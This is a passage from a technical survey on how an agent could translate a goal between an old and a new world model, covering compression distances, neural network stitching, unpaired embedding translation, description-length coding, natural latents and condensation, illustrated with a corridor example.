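To apply this to world models, we first have to serialise each model, which means turning it into a file. The corridor example is too small to use here, because its tables take only 31 bits, or about four bytes, and gzip adds 18 bytes of overhead to every file.

A corridor of a million cells can be stored as a list of each cell's neighbours. If the cells are numbered in order from the left, a short rule generates the whole file. If they are numbered randomly, the file also has to record their order, which takes log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 2.3 MB. Two files that describe the same corridor with different random numberings take at least 4.6 MB together, so the distance between them is about 1. A perfect compressor would give the same answer, because the numberings are unrelated strings.

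De Blanc required that relabelling the states change nothing, and NCD does not meet this requirement. We could number the states in each corridor from left to right before compressing it, but most models have no obvious order, and adding one state might change the numbering everywhere.

Notation has distorted compression distances between real texts. In *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification* (2007), Cebrián Ramos compared the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in English, Russian and Serbian. The Serbian text, written in the Latin alphabet, shared more with the English than with the Russian, although Serbian is much closer to Russian. His remedy was to ignore the characters and compare the pattern of repetitions within each text. A similar method might identify a corridor after its sensor readings were renamed, but numbering the cells randomly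 would still scramble the pattern.

Comparing predictions avoids the numbering problem, since both models use the same actions and sensor readings. But the distance depends on whether we record probabilities or samples. Suppose two identical models predict that each reading is a fair coin toss. If we draw 10,000 readings from each, neither record helps compress the other, and the distance is about 1. If we write down the predicted probabilities instead, the files are identical and the distance is about 0.

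In the closest experiment to this, Tieman and Markou (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026) collected repeated answers from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts. The average distance between two models' answers ranged from 0.484 to 0.859. Part of this came from how often each character appeared, so they shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and removed what the shuffled versions could explain.

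The remaining distance predicted how much models agreed on wrong answers in ten separate benchmarks. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs of models to 0.086 for the most distant. A measure based on the meaning of the answers showed almost no such trend. Distances between outputs can therefore be informative, but Tieman and Markou note that a finite set of outputs does not identify a unique mechanism behind them.

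For an agent with a goal, a model's mechanism can matter more than its predictions. Suppose two corridor models make identical predictions, but one also records which of a million floor tiles are dirty, which no sensor can detect. The distance between their prediction files is 0. If the plain model compresses to 5 KB, the one with the tiles to 130 KB, and the joined file also to 130 KB, the distance between the serialised models is (130 − 5)/130 ≈ 0.96.

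An agent can't tell from either number whether the new model preserves a goal about clean tiles. The one-way length from the new model to the old one is more informative, because it is 125 KB if the new model has lost the tiles and zero if it has gained them. The agent could use this length to rank candidate models by how much of the old one they keep, provided that all the files use the same notation.

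A distance between two models doesn't give a utility for any new state, because it is a single number for the whole pair. The passages that gzip copies from one file to the other form a kind of map, but that map depends on the notation. If both small corridors number their cells from the left, the rows for cells 1 to 3 are identical, and most of the row for new cell 4 matches the row for old cell 4. The label "right end" in the row for new cell 5 also comes from old cell 4. Used as a bridge, these copies give M45. Numbering from the right would give M12 instead.

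A compressor could help compare bridges that have already been proposed. For each bridge, we would use it to rewrite the old model in the new model's notation, append the new model, and measure how many bytes this adds to the compressed file. We would then add the number of bytes needed to write down the bridge itself.

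## Learned maps between neural networks and their cost in bits

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of activations from the previous layer's list, and the final layer gives an answer. The network has no table of states, so the closest thing to its state is its activations at some layer. A bridge between two networks is therefore a map from one network's activations to the other's. Researchers often train such maps but rarely count the bits needed to write one down.

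### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching joins parts of two trained networks. The first layers of network A, the sender, process the input. A small trainable map g converts the resulting activations, and the later layers of network B, the receiver, produce the answer. If A₁ stands for the layers taken from A and B₂ for those taken from B, the stitched network computes

B₂(g(A₁(x))).

Training changes only g. For image networks, g is usually a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that g can learn either from correct labels or from B's outputs.

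The formula has the same form as a translated utility function. If A is the new model and B₂ is the part of the old network that evaluates states, then g is the bridge and B₂ corresponds to U. The residual is the loss that stitching adds. A network's usual training loss, −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct label, is already a code length in bits, so an added loss of 0.02 bits per example comes to 2,000 bits over 100,000 examples.

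Reporting only the added loss leaves out the length of g. In the last stage of ResNet-18, a common image network, each position has 512 activations, so g has 262,656 adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 4.2 million bits, though most of that precision is probably unnecessary. By comparison, the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 images in ten classes, and listing all its labels takes only about 166,000 bits.

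Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed a version of stitching in 2015 to study when two representations are equivalent. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak defined the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus network B's error. They found that networks were compatible even with different initial random weights, training data or tasks. They concluded that successful networks tend to learn similar representations.

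Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) came closer to penalizing the description length of the map g in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They penalized the absolute values of g's weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and plotted accuracy against the sparsity of g. A map with few non-zero weights usually has a shorter description, although the penalty is not measured in bits.

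### Stitches between networks that use different information

A low penalty is weak evidence that two networks represent the same things. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected late layers of one small network to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. They suspected that g was producing activations that differed from B's usual ones but happened to give the right answers.

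Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks whose information they controlled. One network learned to classify plain coloured squares, and another learned to classify grey handwritten digits. They assigned each colour to a digit and trained a stitch from the colour network to the digit network, using only coloured squares. The digit network scored 99.0% on its own task. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer they tried, although none of its input images contained a digit.

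The sender didn't need to be a network. Smith and colleagues generated clusters of random noise, one for each class, and fed them through a stitch into a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. From the fourth block of layers on, accuracy was 100%, whereas the network scored 76% on real photographs. They also stitched a photograph network to one that recognised birdsong. With the stitch just before the final layer, the combined network classified 88% of the photographs correctly, while the birdsong network scored 78% on its own recordings.

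Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of choosing a bridge. They cut a digit network in two and stitched it back together, but trained the stitch so that a 0 came out as a 1, a 7 as an 8, and so on. When the cut was at a later layer, this worked as well as the original network. The correct bridge would have left the activations unchanged, but a bridge that got every digit wrong had no larger residual when measured against the labels used to train it.

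Counting the map's description length would not solve this problem. If each network sorts its inputs into ten tight clusters, the stitch mainly has to specify which cluster goes with which. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible matchings, so specifying one takes about 22 bits once both sets of clusters are known. The rule that red means 0 therefore has a short description and leaves almost no residual. A code that treats all matchings alike also gives the shifted matching the same length as the correct one.

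A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. A network trained on images with altered textures reached only 49% when stitched to the ordinary ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues could not tell from such failures whether no good linear map existed or training had failed to find one.

One stricter method trains g to reproduce B's activations for the same input, rather than to get the final answer right. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares the two methods. But Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching can also make mismatched networks look similar. Their sender was trained on photographs in which one coloured pixel revealed the class, and their receiver was trained on ordinary photographs. In the deep layers, every standard training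 objective made the two look highly similar.

Athanasiadis and colleagues address this by testing with image differences that barely affect the sender, A. They adjust random noise until A's activations are almost the same as for a real photograph. If B relies on the same features as A, it should also respond to the two images in the same way. They train the stitch to match B's responses to the adjusted noise and then test it on real photographs. Agreement between the mismatched networks fell to chance on this test. It can therefore detect that a new model has lost information the old one used, which the ordinary stitching penalty can miss. They tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that no independent measure of true similarity exists to check their results against.

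### Translation without paired examples

All these methods need either labels or inputs that both networks have processed. Some recent methods for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, need neither. Two embedding models give the same passage lists that look unrelated, but each model gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, exploit this with the vec2vec method. It converts embeddings from each model into a shared intermediate form and then into either model's space. It trains on a million embeddings from each model, computed from different texts. The training objective rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real embeddings in the target space. It also penalizes changes to an embedding after translation to the other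 space and back, and changes to the similarities between passages. Like de Blanc's criterion, the method fits maps in both directions without any known matches.

For each translated embedding, Jha and colleagues looked for the closest match among 8,192 candidates in the target space. Across 20 pairings of text models, the closest match was the right passage in 82% to 100% of cases. Some of these pairs were compatible without translation because the models shared an underlying architecture. For the others, untranslated embeddings did no better than guessing.

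The method is less reliable further from its training data. On medical records, the success rate ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of models. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. For one pair, removing either the round-trip requirement or the similarity requirement reduced success from 91% to zero.

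*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) uses a much simpler map than vec2vec, one that is linear and nearly rigid. It groups each model's embeddings into clusters and matches the clusters across models so that their similarities to one another agree as closely as possible. Using the matched clusters as landmarks, it pairs individual embeddings with averages of several similar ones from the other model. It then fits a rotation to these pairs, applies it, finds better pairs and repeats. Dar reports that the method matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 embeddings instead of two million, and runs on an ordinary processor.

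The number of bits needed to describe such a map depends on what the receiver already has. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) describes a view, inspired by Lenc and Vedaldi, that a comparison should not penalise rotations because they leave the information unchanged. But an agent still has to know which rotation to apply. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, which take about 2.4 million bits at eight bits each.

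A receiver with samples from both models needs far fewer bits, because it can recompute the rotation from those samples using Dar's short program and random seed. In the two-part code, however, the receiver has only the old model when the bridge arrives. If the new model were sent first, the bridge would need almost no extra bits, but it would arrive too late to shorten the new model's description.

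### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The length of a map matters most when the map can be nonlinear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network works like some simpler algorithm. An alignment map rewrites the network's activations as another list of the same length and assigns part of that list to each of the algorithm's variables. To test the map, researchers run the network on two inputs, replace one variable's part of the list in the first run with the same part from the second, and convert the list back into activations. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change in the same way as the algorithm's answer does when that variable is replaced.

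Sutter and colleagues prove that, without a limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task. The proof makes four other assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed.
- Different inputs always produce different activations.
- Some setting of each layer's activations leads to every possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in order.

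Since the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can work like a huge lookup table that sends each replacement to activations that produce the required answer.

They also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. A nonlinear map aligned it perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every stage. Maps with one or two layers aligned perfectly only later in the model's training, and linear maps came close only when that training was complete.

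An agent that considered only the residual would therefore see almost no difference between a model that had learned the task and one that had learned nothing. The two models differ in how complicated the map has to be, so a criterion for choosing maps has to count the map's length. Sutter and colleagues say that without an assumption about how networks encode information, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Counting both in bits still requires such an assumption, which is made by choosing a code.

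The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The maps in the experiments did work on unseen test examples, so such tests are not enough to exclude them.

### Paying for the weights or for the mistakes

The direct way to measure the description length of a learned map is a two-part code with rounded weights. A weight that can take one of q values needs log₂ q bits. Suppose a map has 10,000 weights and predicts 100,000 labels. Raising the precision from four bits per weight to eight adds 40,000 bits, so it shortens the total code only if it reduces the loss by more than 0.4 bits per label. The result depends on how the designer rounds the weights and on which values get short code words.

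Prequential coding avoids writing the weights down. The sender and receiver both know the inputs, and they agree on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, including any random seed. For each example, the sender encodes the correct label with the probabilities from the current network. Both then train on that example before going on to the next. The total is

L = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the first i − 1 examples).

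The receiver repeats the same training and ends with the same network. An agent therefore gets a particular map as well as the total message length, although no part of the message describes the map separately. A map that takes many examples to learn makes more errors early in training, which lengthens the message.

Suppose four new states must map to two old ones, "left" and "right". The correct map sends states 1 and 2 to "left" and states 3 and 4 to "right". The examples come in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4. One learner starts with the rule that states 1 and 2 go left and states 3 and 4 go right, and only has to learn how reliable the rule is. After n examples, k of which followed the rule, it gives the rule's prediction a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The other learner works like a lookup table, using the same formula with separate counts for each state.

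| Example | Rule learner: probability of the correct label | Bits | Table learner: probability of the correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.32 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 0.26 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 6/7 | 0.22 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 8/9 | 0.17 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
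| Total | | 3.17 | | 6.34 |

Both learners find the correct map, but the table learner needs twice as many bits because it learns nothing about one state from the others.

A related problem arises with probes, which are small networks that learn to predict some property from another network's activations. Researchers worried that a powerful probe might memorise the answers instead of showing what the larger network encoded. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed probes based on minimum description length, so that a probe's complexity would count against it. Sutter and colleagues list this among several proposed solutions and say that researchers never settled the debate.

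### What the sum says about the weights

Retraining after every example would take too long for a large network, so Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, divide the training data into 40 blocks of increasing size. They encode the first block by giving every class the same probability, train on it, measure the loss on the second, train on both, and so on. They then subtract the final network's loss on all the training data from the total code length. The difference, called the regret, measures the extra bits used while the network was still learning.

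In the small example, the final rule learner gives each correct label a probability of 9/10, so encoding all eight labels with it would take 1.22 bits. The rule learner's regret is 3.17 − 1.22 = 1.95 bits, and the table learner's is 6.34 − 3.32 = 3.02 bits.

According to Yang and colleagues, Blier and Ollivier argued in 2018 that a prequential message must contain the network's description, since the receiver ends up with the network. Yang and colleagues make this precise by showing that, under one condition, the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights. The code for the weights comes from the training procedure and gives short code words to weights that the procedure often produces when the inputs stay the same and the labels vary.

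The condition is that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as anyone could who knew only the inputs and the final weights. It fails if the network fits the data badly, or if it memorises the labels so thoroughly that the weights almost reveal them. Nobody can check this directly for a realistic network.

They therefore tested whether regret predicts how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Across 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate. The correlation with regret was also strong for 99 networks trained on the harder CIFAR-100. Three of those networks had fitted fewer than a quarter of their training examples and had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound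 on a description length.

This is good evidence that regret measures something useful about networks trained in similar ways, but weaker evidence for using regret to rank bridges. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the bridge with the lower regret could still have the longer description. The new data in these experiments also came from the same source as the training data, whereas an agent most needs its bridge to work in situations unlike any it has seen.

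### Short solutions that training does not find

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for a code for transformers that matches program length as closely as possible. They prove that a large enough transformer can run any program, reading it from extra symbols placed before the input. A code can therefore describe the weights for each program in about as many bits as the program itself. As the transformer's size limits increase, the shortest total description under such a code comes within a constant of the shortest under any other two-part code. The same kind of constant limited comparisons between reference machines.

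They also constructed a version that ordinary training methods can try to minimise, in which weights have short descriptions when they cluster around a few values. The test was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, including strings longer than any in training.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
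|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Fit and description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Fit and description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The handmade solution scores far better on the objective, but training from random weights ended with a description more than 3,000 times longer. The measured length of a bridge may therefore reflect the optimiser more than the bridge itself. If the optimiser finds an 870-bit description of a bad bridge and only a 2.8-million-bit description of a good one, choosing the shorter description selects the bad bridge, even if the good one also has an 870-bit description.

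The upper bound also depends on the network's architecture. When Shaw and colleagues combine rounded weights, layers that share their weights and a prefix of adjustable length, their bound for a program of z bits is z bits plus a logarithmic term. If the designer instead stores the program by widening the network, the bound grows with z², which is on the order of a million bits for a 1,000-bit program.

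Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, explain why counting a neural network's weights can greatly overestimate its complexity. In a simple statistical model, each of d parameters needs more precision as the data grow, and describing them all takes about (d/2) · log₂ n bits for n examples. In a neural network, many changes to the weights barely change its predictions, so the weights can be specified less precisely. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code can replace d/2 with a number λ, called the learning coefficient, which can be much smaller. For 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, the usual formula gives about 8,300 bits. If λ were 100, the leading term would be about 1,700 bits.

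Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of λ with how coarsely they could round the weights of Pythia language models before the loss rose by a fixed amount. The models had up to 6.9 billion parameters. Over a large part of training, the two measures were nearly linearly related (R² = 0.98). This suggests that both measure something real, but Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates of λ depend on the estimation method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

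### Whether these lengths can rank two bridges

Even with a perfect optimiser, the choice of learner can determine which of two bridges gets the shorter code. Suppose the alternative to the bridge in the small example sends states 1 and 3 to "left" and states 2 and 4 to "right". A third learner starts with that alternating rule. The table gives the prequential length of the eight labels under each bridge.

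| Learner | First two states go left | Odd states go left |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with the halves rule | 3.17 | 9.30 |
| Starts with the alternating rule | 9.30 | 3.17 |
| Counts each state separately | 6.34 | 6.34 |

Each of the first two learners assigns fewer bits to the bridge that its designer built in, and the third assigns the same number to both. The biases of real networks are less obvious, but with a linear stitch, a rotation will seem to need few bits and a more complicated correspondence many, whichever one is right. The labels in the two columns also differ. If an agent has correct labels for these states, the labels alone rule out one of the bridges. If it has none, it has to assume a bridge before it can compute either sum.

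Comparisons are more trustworthy when both maps have the same architecture, training procedure and examples, and when the gap is large. For example, Sutter and colleagues found that an untrained network needs a much more complicated map than a trained one. When the gap is smaller, researchers could repeat the measurement with different random seeds and orderings of the examples. A 500-bit difference between two maps is probably noise if repeated runs of the same map vary by 2,000 bits. If the runs vary by only 50 bits, the ranking is reliable for that learner, though another architecture could still reverse it.

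## Conditions under which the translation is determined

Every way of ranking bridges by length depends on a choice of code, machine or learner. Two recent theories, natural latents and condensation, are attempts to find conditions under which a concept in one model must be a function of the concepts in another, whatever language the models are written in. This certainty requires assuming more about what the two models share.

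### Two ways to recover one concept

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the cell the agent is in. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents whose latent variables may be completely different. They make three assumptions:

- Both agents divide their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂.
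- Both give the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent variable. This is called mediation.

A is the old model's latent variable and B is the new one's. A is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own, so that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A variable that is redundant and mediates is a natural latent. For example, either of two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium gives a good estimate of the gas's temperature, and the detailed states of the two regions are nearly independent given that temperature.

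If A is redundant and B mediates, then B determines A. To prove this, suppose that some value b of B left two values of A possible, a and a′. Given b, f₁(X₁) = a and f₂(X₂) = a′ would each have positive probability. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given b, both could happen at once. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, so b can allow only one value of A.

The proof also shows how to translate between the models. Applying f₁ to any X₁ that is possible given b gives the translation of b. This method maps states to states, which the shortest program from one model to the other does not necessarily do.

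No condition on A weaker than redundancy would guarantee a translation into every possible new model. The new model could use B = X₁, which is a permissible latent variable because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. By the same reasoning, the model could use B = X₂. A would therefore have to be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

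If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other. An agent translating an old goal only needs the new variable to determine the old one, which requires weaker assumptions. The proof of this direction uses mediation only in the new model, and it uses the shared probabilities only to ensure that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) still agree in that model.

Suppose a chemist who knows nothing about isotopes identifies the element in a sample by testing two chips of it. The chips also share a mix of isotopes, so the element does not explain everything they have in common. But if the two tests still agree under nuclear physics, any nuclear model that explains everything the chips have in common must determine whether the sample is carbon. If one test measured density and the other chemical reactions, they could disagree about a sample rich in carbon-14, and the guarantee would not hold.

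### What this settles in the corridor

Suppose the agent's sensor gives two readings whenever it stops in a cell. The readings match in both corridor models, so the new cell must determine whether the old model's agent is at the left end, at the right end or in between. This rules out M12 and M45, which each send a cell that reads "neither" to an end cell. The exclusion doesn't depend on a 0.15-bit margin or on how anyone lists errors. The goal of standing at the right end translates to new cell 5.

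A longer record can identify old cell 2, though a single reading can't. Let X₁ be everything the agent did and saw before reaching its current cell, and X₂ everything it does and sees afterwards. In the old corridor, counting steps from the last end cell the agent visited gives the same position as counting steps to the next one.

In the new corridor, the two counts can give different results. An agent that walks from the left end to the middle cell has taken two steps, so the old model puts it in old cell 3. If it then takes two more steps to the right end, counting backwards from there puts the middle cell at old cell 2. The old concept is no longer redundant, so the theorem does not determine the choice between M23 and M34.

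Before acting on a translated goal, an agent could check whether two independent ways of recognising the goal still agree in the new model, and consult its designers if they do not.

### Approximate agreement

Real observations rarely allow exact recovery, so Wentworth and Lorell also give an approximate theorem. It uses the conditional entropy H(A|B), the average number of bits needed to state A to someone who knows B. Let ε be the mutual information that remains between X₁ and X₂ once we know B, and let δ be an upper bound on both H(A|X₁) and H(A|X₂). Then

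H(A|B) ≤ ε + 2δ.

To see why, suppose we know B and then learn X₁. At most δ bits of A are still missing. X₁ supplies at most ε + δ bits about A, because it supplies at most ε bits about X₂, and X₂ gives all but δ bits of A.

Their worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Let A be the side that came up more often in the first batch, and B the bias. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so ε is zero. The first batch determines A exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about A, mostly from coins that are nearly fair.

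The theorem therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.12 bits on H(A|B). Tracking the two recovery errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and a direct calculation gives a value of about 0.04 bits.

More detailed concepts are harder to recover. If A instead recorded which of ten equal ranges contained the first batch's share of heads, the second batch would leave about 0.44 of A's 3.3 bits uncertain.

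A small average error can also hide a serious one. In the cat video example, the human's uncertainty after watching averages only about 0.006 bits, but a bridge that relies on the video fails whenever someone has hacked the camera.

Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ become independent once we know some value that each of them determines. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. Only a constant can be recovered exactly from both, and a constant leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. X₁ explains everything the two share, but knowing X₂ still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁.

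The choice of parts can help meet the redundancy condition. One roll of a biased die gives little information about the bias, so the bias is not redundant across single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell therefore group 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500, either of which gives a good estimate of the bias.

### Condensation

A world model has many concepts, and each is relevant to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) starts from a list of given variables and allows a latent variable Y_S for every group S of them. Y_S contributes only to the variables in S, and the latents that contribute to a variable must together determine it.

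In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski compares this to a library. A clerk receives several questions at once and must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. A notebook on differential equations would carry the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so a visitor who asked about both would need only one copy. The aim is to minimise how much text the clerk fetches.

The conditioned score measures this amount in bits. For a set of questions Q,

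score(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | every Y_T for which T contains S and is larger),

where the sum runs over the groups S that overlap Q. The score cannot be less than H(X_Q), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every Q.

For example, four points on a map are all in the same country, chosen from four. Points 1 and 2 share a town, chosen from eight in that country, and points 3 and 4 share a town chosen in the same way. Each point's street is chosen separately from 16. All choices are random, so the country takes 2 bits, each town 3 and each street 4. The table compares three ways to store the addresses.

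| Question | Entropy of the answer | One compressed file | Four full addresses | Country, towns and streets stored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 9 | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Points 1 and 2 | 13 | 24 | 18 | 13 |
| Points 1 and 3 | 16 | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| All four points | 24 | 24 | 36 | 24 |

The compressed file and the last method both take 24 bits, so a criterion that counts only total bits can't distinguish them. Condensation also minimises a code length, but for every set of questions at once, and the compressed file fails on every question except the last.

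Questions about several points also matter, because if the clerk only answered questions about one point, four full addresses would be just as good, and there would be no reason to represent a country or a town separately.

The score's excess over the minimum has two parts. Write Y_Q for all the latents the clerk reads. Then

score(Q) − H(X_Q) = [score(Q) − H(Y_Q)] + H(Y_Q | X_Q).

The part in brackets is zero if each latent depends on the others only through the hierarchy, in which larger groups come above the smaller groups they contain. The other part is zero if the answers reveal everything in the latents. In a perfect condensation, each variable is therefore enough by itself to recover every latent that contributes to it. In the example, each full address reveals its country, town and street.

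### Why two good condensations agree

If two agents have perfect condensations of the same variables, their concepts correspond. For any group S of these variables, each agent's collection of latents for S and all larger groups containing S determines the other agent's collection.

Natural latents explain why this happens in the example. Only the country contributes to both point 1 and point 3. We can determine the country from either address, and the two addresses are independent once we know it, so the country is a natural latent for that pair. In any other perfect condensation, the latents that contribute to both points together also form a natural latent for the pair, so they must correspond one-to-one with the countries, whatever names the other agent uses. The same argument applies to the country and town shared by points 1 and 2.

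Conversely, we can turn a natural latent into a condensation by letting it contribute to every variable and keeping each variable as its own private latent. The agreement theorem for natural latents is then a special case of the one for condensation.

Approximate condensations give a weaker connection. The latents shared within a group can be recovered from all but one of its variables together, but not necessarily from each variable alone. Each variable alone is enough if the group contains almost no smaller-scale structure, such as the towns within a country.

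The agreement theorem also has an approximate version. Some information may be in neighbouring concepts, so recovering one agent's latent can require a somewhat larger set of the other agent's latents. The bound on the remaining uncertainty grows as the latents become harder to recover or more dependent on one another outside the hierarchy.

Some variables have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and X₃ = X₁ XOR X₂. Any two of these bits are independent, so no latent except a constant can be recovered from each of two bits separately. Storing the three bits privately takes 3 bits, but their joint entropy is 2.

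### Condensation with programs

Replacing entropies with program lengths causes a further problem, because a stored string can't be shorter than one bit. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) considers a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99999. Recording one flip still takes a full bit, so recording the bias separately saves no space. Grouping many flips into one variable makes compression possible, but then someone has to choose the groups.

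*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a possible repair in which the program at the top of the hierarchy assigns probabilities to the other strings. Each string then adds −log₂ of its probability to the score, instead of a whole number of digits.

Small questions can require long descriptions even with larger concepts. For an image of two red squares, a good program has one string for what the squares have in common, one for each square, and one that combines the others. Describing a single red pixel requires three of these strings, which together contain far more information than the pixel. The score is close to the minimum only for larger questions, such as those about a whole square or the whole image.

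### Eisenstat's open questions

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat studies a relaxed standard called almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents, requires that each can be recovered from enough of the relevant observations, and allows only slight dependence outside the hierarchy. If the latents in two such condensations contribute to clearly different sets of observations, they should match one-to-one. Even without that separation, a few latents in one condensation determine each latent in the other.

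Eisenstat's main example uses many dice with unknown biases, and each observation can be the sum of two rolls. If each die contributes to enough observations, its bias can be recovered. Eisenstat calls such examples artificial and wants more natural ones.

Overlapping scales are a particular difficulty. In a picture of a tree, we want to infer the tree's overall shape without seeing every branch, but a missing branch may be large enough to change that shape. A similar problem arises in the Ising model of magnetism near its critical temperature, where large regions contain smaller islands of similar shape. Eisenstat asks what the agreement theorem implies about two ways of summarising such a system.

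A random walk is a simpler case. Two agents might summarise it by recording its position at different moments. Their records would not match one-to-one, but a few entries in one should nearly determine each entry in the other, which would be enough to translate an old goal.

Eisenstat also asks how almost perfect condensation relates to code length. The two-part formula for the score partly answers this. If the score is low for every question, both kinds of error are small. The converse holds under a stronger recovery condition, up to an error that can grow with the number of latents.

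### Concepts as reversible parts of experience

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* defines concepts with program lengths alone. It treats an agent's experience as a string I and divides it into two concepts, P₁ and P₂. Any two of the three strings must determine the third, so

K(I|P₁, P₂), K(P₁|I, P₂) and K(P₂|I, P₁)

must all be zero up to logarithmic terms. Single bits related by XOR have this property. For two arbitrary strings, the shortest third string that completes such a set is about as long as their information distance.

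The quality of a division depends on its excess information,

K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I),

which counts whatever the two parts duplicate or add. A low excess doesn't determine the concepts. Putting the whole experience into P₁ and leaving P₂ empty gives almost no excess. So does cutting a random 1,000-bit string in two at any point, which gives about a thousand equally good divisions.

New experience generally goes to the concept that gives it the shortest description. With a simple code for points in space, this becomes the k-means method, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. In the corridor, the new middle cell could go to old cell 2 or old cell 3, and a code that treats left and right alike would give both options the same description length. The proposal recommends moving a piece of experience only when the difference in length is larger than the likely error, which would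 leave the middle cell unassigned.

One agent can make the division definite by sending another a short anchor for each concept, such as an outline of the cat in the first frame of a video. The receiver looks for the reversible division whose parts have the shortest descriptions given their anchors, and so finds the cat in the remaining frames. The total length of the anchors must be at least the excess of the resulting division, up to logarithmic terms. A concept that someone can teach with a few short examples therefore belongs to a division with little excess.

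An agent's designers could store anchors for its goal in the same way. But the result is reproducible because both sides use the same search procedure and tie-breaking rule. A different procedure could turn the same anchors into a different concept.

### What the models have to share

| Theory | Shared observations | Shared way of dividing them | Shared predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | Two parts of the world | The same two parts | The same joint probabilities |
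| Condensation | All the given variables | The same list of variables | The same joint probabilities |
| *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* | Similar experience | Anchors that mark the intended parts | None required, but both agents use the same procedure |

An agent often changes models because the old one made wrong predictions, so the two models rarely agree about everything. The agent can apply the theorem for natural latents to the observations on which the models agree, but it then learns nothing about concepts that those observations don't reveal.

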